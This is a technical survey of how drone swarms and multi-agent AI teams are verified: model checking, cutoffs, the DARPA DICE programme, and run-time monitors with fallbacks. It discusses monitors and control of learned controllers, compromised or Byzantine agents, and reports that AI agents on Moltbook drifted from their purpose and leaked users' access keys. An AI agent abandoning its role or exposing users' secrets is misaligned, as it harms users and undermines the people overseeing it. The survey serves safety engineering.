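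Numbering the handovers fixes this. Each handover raises the token's number by one, and a drone ignores any number that is no higher than the last one it saw. B then discards the late copy, unless it has restarted and lost the number. But the numbers can grow without limit, so the template no longer has a finite set of states. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017) handle such cases in *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* by replacing a number with yes-or-no facts about it, such as whether it is higher than the last one seen. They demonstrate the method on a controller that lets any number of trains through a gate, which is much like sharing the landing pad.

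### Cutoffs and the limit on automatic proof

Someone had to think of the invariant $h+m=1$. Apt and Kozen (1986) showed in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle such questions correctly for every template. If each drone stores one symbol of a computer's memory, a team of $N$ drones can run any program that needs no more than $N$ symbols. A method that could always determine whether some team size reaches the state "finished" could therefore also determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

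Because of this limit, an automatic method has to restrict the designs it accepts or sometimes stop without an answer. It is still possible to find an answer for a particular design, as the token proof shows.

Many methods look for a cutoff, a team size beyond which no new violation can appear. Suppose a controller on the ground hands out the token, and a fault makes it issue a second token after its tenth landing. Two drones that land five times each will trigger this fault, just as a team of a hundred will, so checking two drones is enough to find it. If the controller instead fails when ten drones are waiting at once, checking nine or fewer will miss the fault. Engineers can therefore stop checking at a certain team size only if they can prove that it is the cutoff for their design.

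In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Kouvaros and Lomuscio obtained cutoffs for a restricted class of systems and added the technique to an existing model checker. Their 2017 paper, *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, describes each step in this class as one agent acting alone, one agent acting with the environment, or all the agents and the environment acting together. Two drones therefore cannot pass a token directly, although engineers could model the radio channel as part of the environment. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) gives cutoff procedures for three classes that differ in how agents interact, and it allows agents with different roles.

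Another approach needs no cutoff. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a team of unknown size in logical formulas and uses a solver to determine whether the team can reach an unsafe state. Its example is a swarm of robots attacking a position defended by a robot cannon. This method also depends on restrictions, which determine whether it always finishes and whether its answer is reliable.

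### The size at which a property first holds

Separation gets harder as a team grows, whereas searching needs a team that is large enough. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), therefore asked whether there is a threshold $t$ such that a property holds in every team of $t$ or more agents, rather than whether it holds for every $n$. They call a property emergent if such a threshold exists. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of emergence, but precise enough for a computer to check.

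Their procedure tracks a few robots individually. For the others, it records only which states are occupied, not how many robots are in each. From this it calculates a size $t$ such that the property either holds for every team of at least $t$ robots or fails for every such team. An ordinary check of $S(t)$ then shows which is the case.

They tried this on the Beta algorithm, which is meant to gather robots into a connected group. When a robot loses contact with another, it turns round if too few of its neighbours can still see that robot. When it gains neighbours, it makes a random quarter turn. On a grid of 25 cells, the calculation gave $t=16$. They checked whether every robot knows it will eventually be connected to all the others for good. This property fails with 16 robots, and therefore in every larger team. A designer who saw small groups fall apart in simulation might have tried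 adding robots, but this result proves that would not help. However, the model was very simple, with identical robots that move in step on a grid whose opposite edges join.

### Counting drones instead of following them

A population model records how many drones are in each state, or what share of the team they make up, instead of following each drone. Suppose that each second a searching drone has a 2 per cent chance of starting to dodge another, and a dodging drone has an 18 per cent chance of going back to searching. If $x(t)$ is the share that is searching, the expected share a second later is

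$$x(t+1)=0.98\,x(t)+0.18\,\bigl(1-x(t)\bigr),$$

which settles at 0.9. The equation is no harder to solve for 2,000 drones than for 20. But twice as many drones over the same field meet about twice as often. If the chance of dodging rises to 4 per cent, the searching share settles at 0.82. A population model is therefore easy to enlarge, but engineers must measure its probabilities again for the larger team.

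The search claim gives a simpler calculation. Suppose the army uses no allocator, and each drone independently searches a random tenth of the area. Any given point escapes one drone with probability 0.9 and all $N$ drones with probability $0.9^N$, so the expected coverage is

$$1-0.9^N.$$

This is 89.1 per cent with 21 drones and 90.2 per cent with 22. The army must launch 27 to have 22 left after losing up to a fifth of the team.

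The claim, however, was that the team searches 90 per cent of the area, and a team can average 90 per cent while falling short on many missions. If the area consists of ten equal blocks and each drone chooses one at random, the 22 survivors search at least nine blocks in only 75 per cent of missions, although their average is above the target. To reduce failures to one mission in a thousand, the army needs 48 survivors and must launch 59 drones, more than twice as many as it needs to average 90 per cent.

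Correlation can make this worse. Suppose each of six suppliers provides five drones, and all of a supplier's drones start their random-number generators from the same value. All five then pick the same block, so the thirty drones make only six independent choices. Expected coverage falls from 96 per cent to 47 per cent, and adding more drones from the same six suppliers would not raise it. Correlation can also help. An allocator that sends each drone to a different block covers the whole area with ten drones.

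In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018), Lomuscio and Pirovano prove guarantees about probabilities instead of averages. In their example, agents start in one corner of a grid and leave a count on each cell they visit. They always move to the neighbouring cell with the lowest count, breaking ties at random. Their program calculates a team size large enough to visit every cell within a time limit with a chosen probability.

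| Grid | Agents for 50% | Agents for 95% | Agents for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 20 | 38 | 51 |
| 5 × 5 | 85 | 145 | 183 |

These numbers are high partly because the time limit is as short as possible, just long enough for an agent to reach the farthest cell. Smaller numbers might also work. The calculation took about two seconds for the small grid and 81 seconds for the larger one. For a 10 × 10 grid, the program established in four seconds that a sufficient team size exists, but ran out of time before finding one. The proof assumes that agents make their random choices independently, so drones with the same starting value would invalidate these guarantees too.

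### The cloakroom swarm

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, compared a population model with two kinds of simulation and with real robots. At the University of Bristol, five wheeled robots, each 25 centimetres across, worked in a 3.7-metre-square arena that represented a cloakroom at a public event. Each robot moved at random until it found one of three carriers, then lifted it and took it to a deposit area along one wall.

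The requirements came from an earlier process for assuring swarms. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one at a time may enter an amber zone around it. Fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still for over ten seconds outside the deposit area, so in a swarm of five, one robot doing so violates the requirement.

The researchers produced evidence in four ways:

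1. A simple simulation ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds each. Robots recognised objects perfectly, and carriers disappeared once the robots had delivered them.
2. A more realistic simulation ran ten trials of the same length. It included friction, collisions and sensor noise, and used the same control code as the real robots.
3. A population model counted the robots in six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and avoiding a collision during each of these. The team took its probabilities from the simulations and checked about 55 properties with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.
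4. The real robots ran five trials, while cameras above the arena tracked their positions. The researchers used these trials to check only the fire exit requirement.

Both simulations and the real robots violated the fire exit requirement. The model checker also produced a sequence of steps in which a robot entered the red zone by the eleventh time step. But the time robots spent in prohibited areas differed considerably. The figures below are averages for a 200-second trial.

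| Situation | Realistic simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

In the model based on the simple simulation, a robot was in the red zone at only 14 of 200 time steps, compared with 46 in the model based on the realistic one. So the robots performed worse as the evidence became more realistic. Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected differences because the robots move randomly and small inaccuracies accumulate. They considered it too expensive to run enough physical trials to measure the gap properly. The cameras also failed to detect robots at times, in one case for nearly 23 seconds. Still, all three measures differ in the same direction, and an army that relied on the realistic simulation would have underestimated crowding near the exit by a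 factor of four.

The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the population model took its numbers from the simulations and its results were unlikely to differ from theirs. It is also much easier to agree that a requirement fails than that it holds, since one bad run is enough to show failure. The researchers suggested marking the exit with a radio beacon that robots would avoid, but they had not yet tested whether this would meet the requirement.

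The work improved the design. In the simple simulation, robots spent more time avoiding each other than doing their jobs, which could bring the swarm to a standstill. The verification engineers also noticed that the simulation had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one. But the model described five robots, and nobody repeated the study with ten or fifty, so it provides evidence about combining methods but doesn't show whether they scale.

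### Mixed types and learning

Most of these proofs assume identical agents, which suits a swarm from a single supplier better than a system-of-systems. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that their methods can handle several templates, but they mostly present the single-template case for simplicity. Each additional template makes the check larger. If the cutoff were three drones per template, six types would mean checking 18 drones, with up to $10^{18}$ joint states at ten modes each. With three software versions of each type in service, there would be 18 templates and 54 drones to check. Every release would also change a template, and engineers would have to recalculate its cutoff.

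The token proof extends much more easily to mixed teams because it depends only on the rules for the token. It holds for any mixture of drone types as long as every drone follows those rules, which the army can write into each supplier's contract. It also holds after an update if the new release does not change the token software and no other program on the drone can alter the token. The search claim has no such simple condition, because how much ground the team covers depends on how fast each type flies, how well it sees and how often it dodges.

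A team whose membership changes during the mission also needs a different model, because $S(n)$ has the same $n$ agents throughout. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, uses a model in which agents can join and leave while the system runs. This fits the drone team more closely than a separate proof for each fixed size.

Researchers have also begun to study learned components. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, study teams of arbitrarily many agents that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Their work shows that a template can include a neural network. But drones that learn separately in the field no longer share a template, so a proof for any number of copies is of little use.

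### Members that fail or lie

The army's search claim allows for losing a fifth of the drones, but a faulty drone that keeps flying can do more harm than one that drops out. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2017 method adds a second template for faulty agents, in which a value can get stuck, flip from true to false, or drift up or down. The method then checks whether a property holds in teams of every size when at most one agent in $\lambda$ is faulty. Setting $\lambda=5$ matches the army's allowance of a fifth. Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the method to the Alpha algorithm, another way of keeping robots together, to find what share of faulty robots the algorithm tolerates.

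The property might have to hold whatever the faulty agents do, or it might only have to become true again after each fault. Recovery is good enough for the search claim if the team still finishes in time, but not for the separation claim, because drones cannot undo a collision.

This method also gives some protection against an enemy because the model checker, unlike random testing, considers every possible timing and combination of the listed faults, including the worst. But it covers only those faults, and an enemy who captures a drone can make it do things that no ordinary fault would cause. Even with numbered handovers, a captured drone that holds token number 8 could send number 9 to two others. Neither has seen that number before, so both would accept it and land. Digital signatures would not prevent this, because the captured drone can sign both messages.

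To detect such a lie, the drones must compare the messages they have received, but this does not always show who lied. Suppose drone A tells B to go left and C to go right, and C truthfully tells B that it was told to go right. B would have heard the same if A had told both to go left and C had lied, so B cannot tell which of them is lying. More generally, a classic result in distributed computing shows that if messages carry no signatures, a team can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are dishonest. Like the token proof, this limit holds for every team size.

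### DARPA's plan for 100,000 agents

DARPA wants far larger teams, whose agents can fail, lie or lose track of their task. Its call for proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), describes a three-year programme on teams of AI agents from different suppliers, with many of the agents built on large language models. A central planner usually directs such teams now. DARPA considers this too slow and fragile for war, because the planner limits the size of the team and the whole team fails if the planner does. In DICE, agents would divide the work among themselves, and local rules would keep their joint behaviour predictable.

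The programme has three technical tasks. One is coordination, which DARPA suggests could be done by auction, for example. An agent that receives a mission bids for the part it can do and passes the rest to others. If it later fails, the others hold a new auction for its part alone. Another task is to keep each agent in its role. Researchers might adjust a model's internal workings directly where they have access to them, and for closed models they might edit the agent's memory or design incentives for good behaviour. The teams working on these two tasks will jointly build an adaptor, which is software that connects to each agent. Separate teams will do the remaining task, building the simulations and testing the results.

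*Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (Jha, 2026), the programme manager's presentation to possible bidders, gives provisional targets for each phase. "Byzantine" agents are those that may misbehave in any way, including by working together.

| Measure | Phase 1, 9 months | Phase 2, 15 months | Phase 3, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
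| Messages between agents | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Agents failed or compromised | 20%, ordinary failures | 20%, Byzantine | 33% |
| Messages needed to recover, for $N$ agents | in proportion to $N^2$ | in proportion to $N\log N$ | in proportion to $N$ |
| Reasoning steps for which an agent keeps its role | 1,000 | 1,000 under attack | 10,000 under attack |

The recovery targets matter most for scaling. With 100,000 agents, $N^2$ is 10 billion, or 10,000 times the number of messages in the whole mission, so a method that met only the first recovery target could not work at full scale. The final target for compromised agents is ambitious, since 33 per cent is just below the theoretical limit of a third. The number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents, at ten per agent in every phase.

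DARPA suggests measuring whether an agent keeps its role by splitting its error into a systematic part and a variable part, and counting only the variable part as a loss of coherence. A drone that should search the north but always searches the south would therefore count as perfectly coherent. For this reason, DARPA also asks for ways to measure whether agents are still serving the mission.

Jha cited Moltbook, an online network for AI agents, as evidence that agents left to themselves drift from their purpose. Agents there had revealed their users' access keys. But in the same data, only 15 per cent of active agents were classed as autonomous, while people had influenced 55 per cent, so people may have caused some of the drift.

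Proposals were due on 25 August 2026, so DICE has no results yet. Its teams will compete against a centrally directed system in the first phase and against each other later. All the trials will be simulated without detailed physics, and DARPA's *DICE* web page says the programme will not develop or deploy autonomous systems in the real world. The testers will simulate a compromised agent by instructing it to misbehave, so the trials will measure how well the other agents cope, not how easily an enemy could take one over.

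DARPA asks for "invariants or statistical guarantees" about how long agents keep their roles, which the coordination software could rely on. The error budget is a problem for statistical guarantees too, because the expected number of failures increases with the number of agents. If each agent has a one in a thousand chance of abandoning its role during a mission, a team of 100,000 can expect about a hundred agents to do so in each mission.

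An invariant would not weaken as the team grows, but proving one about a language model is hard because nobody can write a small template that covers everything the model might do. The engineers could instead assume that the model may request anything and put the token rules in a separate program that alone controls landing. The landing proof would then hold for any number of language-model drones, as long as no drone can bypass that program. The proof would not show that the drones search the area well, because that still depends on what the models decide.

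## Monitors and fallbacks during operation

A small program with sole control of the landing pad protects it from anything the drones' other software does. Run-time assurance extends this protection to the rest of the flight. A trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and switches to a trusted fallback before the drone breaks a limit. The army then needs its strongest evidence for the monitor and the fallback, which can be simple and rarely changed, while suppliers keep updating the controller.

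Providing monitors and fallbacks during operation was one of the five goals that the Department of Defense working group set in 2015. The group argued that the armed forces could field a learning system without exhaustive testing if engineers could bound its behaviour.

### The parts of the mechanism

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter between the controller and the machine. In a search drone, the untrusted controller is the planning software. A monitor compares the positions and speeds of the drone and its neighbours with the limits. A switch sends the motors either the planner's command or the fallback's, and the fallback is a simple manoeuvre such as braking to a hover. The transition also needs attention, because the drone may be tilted and halfway through a turn when the fallback takes over. *Comparing Run Time Assurance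 Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) divides a spacecraft's control system in the same way, which lets the designer isolate the unverified parts.

A machine can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. They therefore distinguish between the states that are within the limits now and the smaller set from which the fallback can keep the machine within the limits indefinitely. The monitor has to keep the machine in the smaller set.

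Engineers can calculate that set in advance, so the monitor only has to make a quick comparison in flight. This calculation becomes intractable for complex machines. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback during the flight, starting from the state that the controller's next command would produce. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends somewhere the machine can safely remain, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. This method copes better with changing surroundings, but a long prediction is more sensitive to sensor noise than a short one.

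The switch also has to hand control back. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the controller may take the drone straight back towards the limit, and the drone will keep switching between the controller and the fallback. Designers can prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a human giving approval.

### Why the drones must act at 29 metres

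Switching is safe if the time left before the drones break the limit exceeds the time they need to detect the danger, switch and recover. Suppose two drones approach head-on at 10 metres per second each, and each can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Each needs 10 metres to stop, or 20 metres for the pair. If detection and switching take 0.2 seconds, the drones close another 4 metres before braking starts, and they must end up 5 metres apart. With $v$ for the closing speed, $\delta$ for the delay and $a$ for each drone's braking, the monitor must act at a distance of

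$$d = 5 + v\,\delta + \frac{v^2}{4a} = 5 + 20\times 0.2 + \frac{20^2}{4\times 5} = 29\ \text{m}.$$

At constant speed, the drones would cover the 24 metres to the limit in 1.2 seconds, but they need 2.2 seconds to react and stop. They still stop before the limit because they slow down on the way, so the monitor has to account for braking when it calculates the time left.

Old data increase the distance at which the monitor must act. Suppose the other drone's reported position is one second old. If the monitor compares it with its own drone's position at that same moment, it gets the distance between them a second ago. The drones have since closed another 20 metres, so the monitor must act when the calculated distance is 49 metres. If it uses its own drone's current position, it needs to allow only for the 10 metres the other drone has flown, and can wait until 39 metres. A monitor that cannot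 tell how old a report is must always assume the longest possible delay, so it brakes too early when the data are fresh.

The calculation also holds only if both drones brake. If only one does, it stops after 10 metres while the other keeps approaching at full speed, and no trigger distance is large enough. The monitor therefore relies on the other drone braking, which that drone's supplier has to guarantee in its contract. The camera also needs enough range. If it reliably reports drones only within 20 metres, as in the contract discussed earlier, the monitor's first warning would come 9 metres too late.

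### From Simplex to smaller corrections

Run-time assurance of this kind goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s for a single controller running a single machine. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers have proved safe. Hobbs and colleagues report that ASTM, a standards body, has since published a standard based on Simplex for uncrewed aircraft.

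Requiring advance proof that the fallback is safe rules out some of the best candidates. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation. The fallback can then be a neural network, because the monitor checks each escape path it proposes. If the latest path fails, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one of their two case studies, neural networks that occasionally output unsafe commands still prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft.

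A later form of run-time assurance changes the controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. Let $h(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, and $u_{\text{des}}$ the command that the controller wants. The filter sends

$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),$$

the nearest command to the desired one that does not use up the margin too fast. The constant $\alpha$ is positive, so a large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all.

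If we ignore the delay, the two drones can still stop 5 metres apart when their closing speed is at most $\sqrt{4a(d-5)}$, which is 20 metres per second at a distance of 25 metres and 10 metres per second at 10 metres. If the drones are 10 metres apart and both planners command 10 metres per second forward and 3 to the side, a filter that enforces this limit can cut each drone's forward speed to 5 and leave its sideways speed unchanged. The drones then pass each other, whereas a Simplex switch would have stopped both.

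The correction avoids an abrupt change from one controller to another, but it takes more computing than a switch, which matters on a small drone. If neither planner commands any sideways motion, the drones can also end up hovering 5 metres apart, each blocking the other, so the search stops even though the separation claim still holds.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best evidence for run-time assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the untrusted controller is a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less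 than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path of this one recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path, plus a buffer, touches the ground, it takes control. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Hobbs and colleagues say this order of priorities proved critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said in a study that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

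To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less than that left before recovery becomes impossible, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation is not a nuisance. At such speeds, a pilot who overrode the recovery for just 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds more feet of altitude, according to a test engineer quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre.

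Air Combat Command, which is responsible for US Air Force fighters, reports 103 test flights up to 2010 with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failure. If those fly-ups were a fair sample of real emergencies, the failure probability would be below about 0.18 per cent per activation, with 95 per cent confidence. Testers could gather so many trials because they could create the danger on purpose instead of waiting for a rare failure to occur by chance.

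| Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the system entered service, for the F-16's remaining life | 14 | 10 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's count since September 2014 | 11 | 12 |
| Manufacturer's count | at least 12 | at least 13 |

The forecast appeared on the trade site DefenceTalk. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* attributes the higher one to a Lockheed Martin executive. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious. AFRL also states that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The saves do not establish the 98 per cent figure, which describes what the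 system is capable of.

There is much less evidence on nuisance activations. A pilot from a US Air Force test squadron told the website Fighter Sweep that his unit had three in 1,000 hours of flying, but he was recalling this informally, and test pilots fly more aggressively than most. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* says that engineers have adjusted the predictions, recoveries and buffers since 2010 to make nuisance activations less likely, but it gives no rate.

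Moving the system to another type of aircraft requires new engineering. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes years of work to adapt them. Taiwan first raised the issue with the United States in 2018, and in January 2026 its defence minister hoped to finish installation by the end of 2027. The United States released new flight software for joint testing only in July, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system cannot work if the aircraft's mission computer, which supplies its data, fails.

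The main limitation of this evidence for a drone team is that the ground is stationary, whereas a neighbouring drone moves and may have its own fallback.

### Learned controllers and small teams

Monitors are well suited to learned controllers because they can work without information about how the controller reaches its decisions. In flight tests, people still do part of the monitoring. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports that DARPA and the US Air Force are flying F-16s that AI software can control, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. The Robotarium, a laboratory swarm that researchers program remotely, has a filter that corrects commands to protect its robots from users' code.

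*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every agent in a team without a central controller its own monitor, switch and fallback. Each monitor uses only the states of its own agent and the neighbours it can sense. At every time step, it calculates the worst they could do before the next step. If that could leave a pair unable to brake in time, the agent switches to its fallback. It switches back only when the pair would remain able to brake in time over several steps, which prevents constant switching.

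A pair's safety depends on what both agents do, and they cannot agree on a plan in time. Mehmood and colleagues therefore split the duty equally. If two drones must together slow their approach at 4 metres per second squared, each must contribute 2, whatever the other does. The proof of safety uses induction over time steps, much as for circular contracts. If every agent starts in a recoverable state and uses the mechanism, a team of any size stays safe.

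They tested the method in simulation only:

- Fifteen agents had to form a flock without coming closer than 2 units of distance. With an ordinary flocking rule alone, they broke this limit several times in the first 40 of 50 seconds. With the monitors they never did, and the flock settled in about 18 seconds instead of 40. The fallbacks were in control for 2.47 per cent of the time.
- Four ground robots passed through a series of waypoints on deliberately conflicting routes and kept their distance.
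- A small electricity grid kept its voltages within limits for two simulated seconds.

These are single demonstrations, and the theorem is stronger evidence than the flock of fifteen. But the theorem requires all agents to be identical and to sense their neighbours' positions and speeds accurately. The fallback must also always have an action that satisfies every neighbour's constraint at once. The proof assumes such an action exists, but a drone with others closing in from all sides may have none. Mehmood and colleagues left mixed teams and physical robots to future work, and the six-supplier team needs results for both.

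### Whether monitors scale

Local monitors divide the work well because each one checks only the neighbours near enough to matter. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs, but each monitor's workload depends on how crowded the air is. Adding a drone of a known type adds another copy of a monitor that engineers have already verified. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat that verification when the controller changes either, which would spare the army much of the work of weekly updates.

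A monitor also makes the error budget easier to meet. Suppose a planner gives a dangerous command in one mission in a hundred, and the monitor misses one danger in a thousand. If these events are independent, the drone breaks its limit in one mission in 100,000, which is the target for each drone in a team of a hundred. Testers could support the monitor's assumed miss rate by deliberately provoking 2,995 dangers and confirming that it catches them all. However, the army still needs some evidence about the planner, because a bad update that raises the rate of dangerous commands to one in ten would make the drone break its limit ten times as often. The two failures may also not be independent, for example if the planner and the monitor use the same camera.

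Two fallbacks that are each safe alone can cause a collision together. Suppose two drones are flying at 10 metres per second, one 7 metres behind the other, and the follower takes 0.2 seconds to react when the leader brakes. If both brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, the follower gains 2 metres on the leader and stops 5 metres behind it. If the leader's supplier then improves its brakes to 5 metres per second squared, the leader stops in 10 metres instead of 20, the follower gains 12 metres, and the two collide. The follower would have needed a gap of 17 metres to keep the same 5-metre margin. Every test of the leader alone would have confirmed the update as an improvement, because it made the leader better at avoiding whatever is in front of it.

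*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) addresses interactions between components by combining monitors with contracts. For the drones, a contract could set both a maximum and a minimum braking rate for each type. This would remove the problem between followers and leaders but lengthen the stopping distance in head-on encounters.

Fallbacks for different limits can also conflict within one drone. A drone that dodges a neighbour near the edge of the search area may have to leave the area. Hobbs and colleagues describe two responses. One is to design a single system that handles all the limits together, as in a US project that combines ground and mid-air collision avoidance. A combined system finds better manoeuvres but adds a lot of cost and time. The other is to keep a separate monitor for each limit and deal with the most critical danger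 first, as a pilot would. Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace, but the drone may, by design, break one limit to stay within another. The army's three claims do not include an order of priority, so somebody has to decide before the flight which limit should give way.

### False alarms, jamming and combat

False alarms increase with the number of monitors. If each drone has one per 100 hours, a team of a hundred would have one an hour. At the F-16 test squadron's informal rate, the same team would have one about every three hours and twenty minutes. How much this matters depends on the fallback. A drone that brakes and then flies on loses a few seconds of searching, whereas one that lands may be out of the mission. Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but leaves less time to recover from real danger.

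These sums treat the alarms as independent, but an enemy jammer that blocks satellite positioning over the whole area can trigger every monitor at once. If each drone's fallback is to fly home, thirty drones converge on one landing pad without knowing exactly where they are. A fallback therefore has to work when the entire team uses it, as well as when one drone uses it among healthy neighbours. Drones that measure their distance from each other directly, by camera or radar, could still keep apart, but the enemy would have interrupted the search without damaging any of them.

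A fallback also needs to end in a safe state. A drone that can hover may stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles. Over a hostile town, either one becomes an easy target, and landing may hand the drone to the enemy. The drone may have no state that stays safe for long, only one that is safe for the next minute. Hobbs and colleagues mention research that provides guarantees for a limited time in such cases. Auto GCAS lets the pilot accept more risk for low flying by choosing a mode with smaller buffers. A commander could have a similar choice for the drones, but each setting would need its own evidence.

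### What a monitor cannot measure

A monitor needs a quantity it can measure reliably, a limit to compare it with, and a fallback that still works when the alarm is triggered. The army's claims differ in how well they meet these conditions. The last row adds a claim an armed team would need.

| Claim | What the monitor could measure | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Drones stay 5 metres apart | Distance and closing speed | Brake or move aside |
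| Drones stay inside the area | Own position and speed | Turn back |
| The team searches 90 per cent in 30 minutes | Ground searched, drones left and time left, for the whole team | Replan, or warn the commander |
| The team attacks only lawful military targets | No direct measurement; only indirect signs | Withhold fire |

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work on run-time assurance concerns vehicle safety, and instead checks whether a high-level command leaves the mission achievable, given the remaining checkpoints and budget. This approach would suit the search claim. If 24 drones together search 4 per cent of the area per minute and have covered 60 per cent after 20 minutes, they need another 7.5 minutes and have ten. If they reach 60 per cent only after 25 minutes, they have five and can no longer succeed. The monitor can report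 this or, better, reject an earlier plan that would lead to it. But no local monitor has the necessary information, and no simple manoeuvre can make up the missing coverage.

Correct target identification is harder to monitor because checking it requires establishing what the object really is, which is the untrusted classifier's own task. A second classifier trained on similar pictures may make the same mistakes. A simpler monitor can enforce surrounding conditions, such as a permitted area for attacks, agreement between two kinds of sensor, or a human's approval. These conditions reduce the number of wrong attacks, but a bus inside the permitted area would still pass the area check. Indirect signs can also mislead, as in 2003, when the Patriot crew received no reply to their electronic challenge from an aircraft that was a friendly Tornado. Withholding fire is a simple fallback, but the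 monitor has no reliable signal for when to use it, and there may be no fallback once a drone has fired.

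## Simulation and the reuse of test evidence

A monitor cannot ensure that the team searches 90 per cent of the area, so the army needs evidence before the flight that it will. Gathering new evidence for every configuration could take millions of missions. Instead, the army can rerun the same tests in simulation after each change, or keep earlier results and decide how much weight to give them.

### From a simulated team to a field trial

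Testers usually start with a simulation and replace its parts with real ones as the system matures. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends this order and calls the mixture live, virtual and constructive testing. Live tests use real machines, virtual tests put real people at the controls of simulated machines, and constructive tests simulate both.

| Stage | What is real | What it can show | What it misses |
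|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing | How hundreds of drones might divide the work | Faults in the suppliers' software |
| Real software in simulated surroundings | The software that will fly | Wrong decisions and misread messages | Any effect of wind, sensors or radio that the simulation lacks |
| Surrogate aircraft | The software, the air and the signals | How the software copes with real wind and noise | How the final drone brakes and turns |
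| Real drones mixed with simulated ones | Some drones, the network and the operator | Whether one person can direct a large team | Physical interference between real and simulated drones |
| Field trial | The whole team | Interactions that nobody modelled, if they occur that day | Rare events and other conditions |

Simulating drones in more detail can reduce the number that one computer can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes two simulators that Northrop Grumman built for a swarm programme. One ran the real robots' code on simulated camera and laser data, and could handle about ten robots on a single computer. The other could handle more than 100 because it used short routines to imitate the robots' software and rough estimates in place of sensor data. Even the detailed simulator represented robots as boxes and had no physics engine, so it could not show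 how the draught from one drone's rotors disturbs another.

Simulation may also save less time than it seems to. The Department of Defense warns that some decision software works properly only in real time. Running 2,995 half-hour missions one after another would then take 62 days in a simulator too, although a hundred copies running in parallel would finish in 15 hours. The army also needs the suppliers' actual software for these runs, and the guidebook notes that the army may have to negotiate contracts to get that software.

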